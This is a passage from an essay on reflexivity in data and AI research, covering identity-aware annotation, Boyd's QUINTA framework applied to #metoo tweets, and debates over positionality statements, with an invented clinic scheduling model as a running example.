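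In *Ethnographies of Datasets*, Poirier (2020) describes teaching with R notebooks, files that hold code, results and prose together. Poirier warns that several other ways of teaching data ethics may lead students to see criticism as a compliance task before the analysis or an audit after it. This is a good reason to make criticism part of the analysis, which a notebook allows, though people who see only the finished chart will still miss it.

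### Labels with a person behind them

Developers train language models to behave acceptably partly by having people judge examples of text. When these annotators disagree, developers often use the majority's answer or an average. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, instead asked annotators to say how their own position and experience had shaped each judgement.

They recruited 30 workers aged 19 to 67 through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Fourteen were men, 13 were women and three were non-binary. Seventeen described themselves as White and ten as Black. The task had three stages:

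1. Workers stated their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had affected their lives, for better or worse.
3. They rated the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products. They then highlighted the passages that mattered to them, tagged each with parts of their identity, and briefly explained the connection.

The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A White woman thought it was telling her she wasn't pretty enough. An average of their ratings would have hidden both reactions. Another Black woman drew on her gender when she judged the job advertisement and on her ethnicity when she judged the beauty products. A fixed list of each worker's characteristics would not have shown which characteristic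 influenced each judgment.

Some workers also stated the limits of their own knowledge. One wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. Another called the job advertisement "very fair", then realized that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent non-native speakers. An engineer who saw only the ratings would not learn of either doubt.

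The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the questions about identity caused these second thoughts. Rereading the text might have been enough. The workers had also just answered questions about gender and ethnicity, and the researchers had written both texts around gender discrimination, which may have made those subjects seem more relevant. One worker criticized the beauty advertisement largely for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender". Arzberger and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the study doesn't show whether the extra information would improve one.

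The task was demanding for participants. In follow-up interviews with five of them, a man said that remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional", and a woman described feeling guilty about the advantages of being White. Another participant was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until reassured that Prolific would not pass it on. Some workers wrote only a word or two. The researchers interpret this as a choice not to put in more effort, although people on such platforms also have good reason to hurry. The researchers also warn that a combination of personal details could identify someone even under a pseudonym.

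The method is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so each fairness rating cost about £2.40. At that price, 100,000 ratings would cost £240,000. Arzberger and colleagues suggest using the method only for judgements where much is at stake or values conflict. It would also be reasonable to let workers skip any question about themselves without losing pay.

### QUINTA from start to finish

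In *QUINTA* (Quantitative Intersectional Data), Boyd (2025) presents a framework for teams that want to examine their assumptions throughout a project. At every stage, researchers ask who is in the data, how their methods might increase inequality, and how they themselves relate to the data.

Boyd demonstrates it on Twitter posts about sexual violence. The activist Tarana Burke began using the phrase "me too" in 2006 in her work with women of colour, but many people date the movement from a tweet by the actress Alyssa Milano in October 2017. The table gives a simplified question for each stage, with Boyd's study and the invented clinic as examples.

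| Stage | Question | In Boyd's study | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Why are we doing this, and who benefits? | Earlier research had centred on white women, so Boyd looked for other survivors | Managers want fewer empty slots, while patients may want someone to answer the telephone |
| Collection | Whom does our source leave out? | Boyd followed mentions outwards from Burke and Milano, because random samples favour very active users | People who gave up before they could book have no record |
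| Cleaning | Whom do we silence by tidying the data? | Keeping only English posts excluded many in East Asian languages | Deleting records without an address removes homeless patients |
| Exploration | Do our measures suit the people we want to learn about? | Counting retweets would have favoured the largest groups | An overall error rate may hide poor results for patients who need an interpreter |
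| Modelling | Whom does this model make more or less visible? | Boyd compared two ways of simplifying the network of hashtags | A model trained on past attendance can't represent new patients well |
| Interpretation | Are we treating one group's experience as everyone's? | Smaller communities appeared, but Indigenous communities in the US were still missing | "Unreliable patients" may include people who rang to cancel |

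The modelling stage is the most instructive. Boyd made two versions of the network. In one, she removed the points with the fewest connections, a common way to simplify. In the other, she kept those points and removed the largest one, the hashtag #metoo. This cut the number of connections from 83 to 65 and made hashtags such as #metooqueer, #metoodisabled and #metooblackchurch easier to see. By putting the two versions side by side, she shows readers how much an ordinary technical choice affects whom they notice.

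A hashtag doesn't show how many people belong to a community, or whether they think of themselves as one. Someone would have to ask them, and QUINTA doesn't require this. Boyd designed it for researchers to examine themselves, partly because some teams lack the resources to involve other people. It could help the clinic's team notice that homeless patients were missing from the data, but not find out what those patients would have said. Boyd applied the framework to her own earlier work, so it isn't yet clear how useful other teams would find it. She warns that it could become "a fig leaf" for people who don't use it conscientiously.

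### Positionality statements as a test case

A positionality statement is a short passage in which researchers describe the identities, experiences or beliefs that may have influenced a study. It is the most common way to put reflexivity into a paper, and social scientists have used it for longer than computing researchers have. In *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024) searched 131 studies of diversity in software engineering, all from before June 2020. None contained the words "positionality" or "reflexivity", and only one had a section called a position statement. Four others addressed the subject indirectly. In one of these, the team noted that two women and two men had interpreted the answers to a survey about gender, which helped guard against bias.

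The statements have since spread in AI research. In 2024 the conference where Widder presented humble technical practices recommended that authors include one, and the number of statements rose sharply. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reviewed every such statement from the conference between 2018 and 2024. Some were thoughtful, but in others the authors disclosed an identity without discussing how it affected the research, or used identity to excuse their choices of method. Few authors reflected on what it meant to work for a company. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (Singh, Dechant and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, surveyed 75 researchers, and found that many people see the statements as box-ticking.

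The AI papers *RAI Guidelines* (2023) and *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) both place their authors in a Western country in the 21st century, give the number of men and women, and list the regions they come from. Both conclude that "our positionality may have influenced the subjectivity inherent in" nearly every stage of the research. A reader can't tell from this what a different team might have done. Widder's positionality statement is more useful because he explains that men in technical roles probably saw him as one of their own, which could have affected what they told him.

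#### Who takes the risk

Statements can also expose people. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) points out that if only a few researchers in a field share a characteristic, a reviewer may be able to identify who wrote an anonymous paper. It also warns that readers may treat one author as the representative of a whole marginalized group. Glessmer (2024) reports Oswald's argument that journals and reviewers who demand disclosure have power over authors, often don't acknowledge it, and may in effect force people to "out" themselves.

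The burden of disclosing one's position falls unevenly on researchers. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found that 23% of the papers it reviewed reported the researchers' positions. Researchers who disclosed their positions typically said they belonged to the marginalized group under study, and they rarely discussed their own privilege. Gani and Khan argue in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* that declaring privilege can reinforce the hierarchy it describes, so asking privileged researchers to disclose more may not help.

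#### Whether to keep them

Savolainen and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, give three reasons to abandon positionality statements. Authors can't describe their own position credibly, because that position limits what they notice. Science reduces bias through a collective search for truth, so details of authors' lives are unnecessary. Disclosure also undermines the rules that keep judgements of research impartial.

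Haraway would partly agree with the first objection, since she held that even self-knowledge takes interpretation. But the objection shows only that a statement will be incomplete. Authors who can't identify all their assumptions can still report correctly who paid them. Harding's point about assumptions that a whole research community shares counts against the second objection. A statement won't correct those assumptions either, and bringing in people who don't share them would be more effective. Authors can address the objection about impartiality by adding the statement after peer review. Arzberger and colleagues left theirs out of the version they submitted anonymously.

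In *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, Cordoba replies to critics that people shape quantitative research as much as any other kind. This is true, but it doesn't follow that every paper needs a paragraph about its authors' identities. Authors who want to disclose something can do so as a group, or mention lived experience without giving details, as the University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* suggests. Singh and colleagues would let authors decide what a statement says and would not treat having one as a sign of rigour.

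Authors could also concentrate on the parts of their position that affected a decision. The clinic's team might write:

> The clinic's finance office paid for this study, and none of us has worked at a reception desk. At first, we treated every empty slot as a patient's failure to attend. We changed this after a receptionist told us about the telephone line, but we have not looked for other ways the clinic itself might cause absences.

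This statement doesn't reveal anyone's ethnicity, health or sexuality, and it gives readers something to check, unlike a list of the authors' identities. Schroeder and colleagues found that authors seldom consider the influence of industry, so an author's employer and funder would be good subjects to start with.

### Reflective design and humble technical practices compared

Widder, like Sengers and colleagues, wants people to notice what a technical frame leaves out, but their purposes differ. Widder wants to change whose knowledge counts, while Sengers and colleagues want people to become aware of values they have absorbed unconsciously, so that they can choose whether to keep them. The museum guide helped visitors see their visit differently, but it didn't give them a say in what the museum displayed. Reflective designers may also raise questions that users find uncomfortable or didn't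 want to ask, which is somewhat at odds with Widder's wish to defer to what people already know about their own lives.

The two approaches also reach different people. Statements of limits mostly reach people who read papers, attend talks or choose systems for others. Few patients will read a model card, but a patient can answer a text message about a missed appointment. Reflective design, however, depends on people having something to use. A person recorded by a police camera in the street has no screen on which a designer could prompt a question, so they need the people in charge of the camera to know its limits.

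Reflective designers have tried their systems with users and reported what those users noticed, whereas nobody appears to have tested humble technical practices under that name. The reflective designers' trials are usually small, however, and the designers often judge their own work. For Affector, a video link between two friends' offices that distorted the picture according to sensor readings, the same people were designers, users and evaluators. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers (2015) explain that the team kept diaries and gave a third collaborator the role of external evaluator, partly to answer the suspicion that "anything goes". They also think researchers in their field are freer to design unusual systems than to evaluate them in unusual ways, because colleagues want proof that a system works.

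An ordinary comparison could still answer some of the questions. The museum could give half its visitors the standard guide and half the guide with imprints, and invite everyone to comment on the art. If leaving an imprint made visitors feel that their views were worth something, more people in the second group would probably comment.
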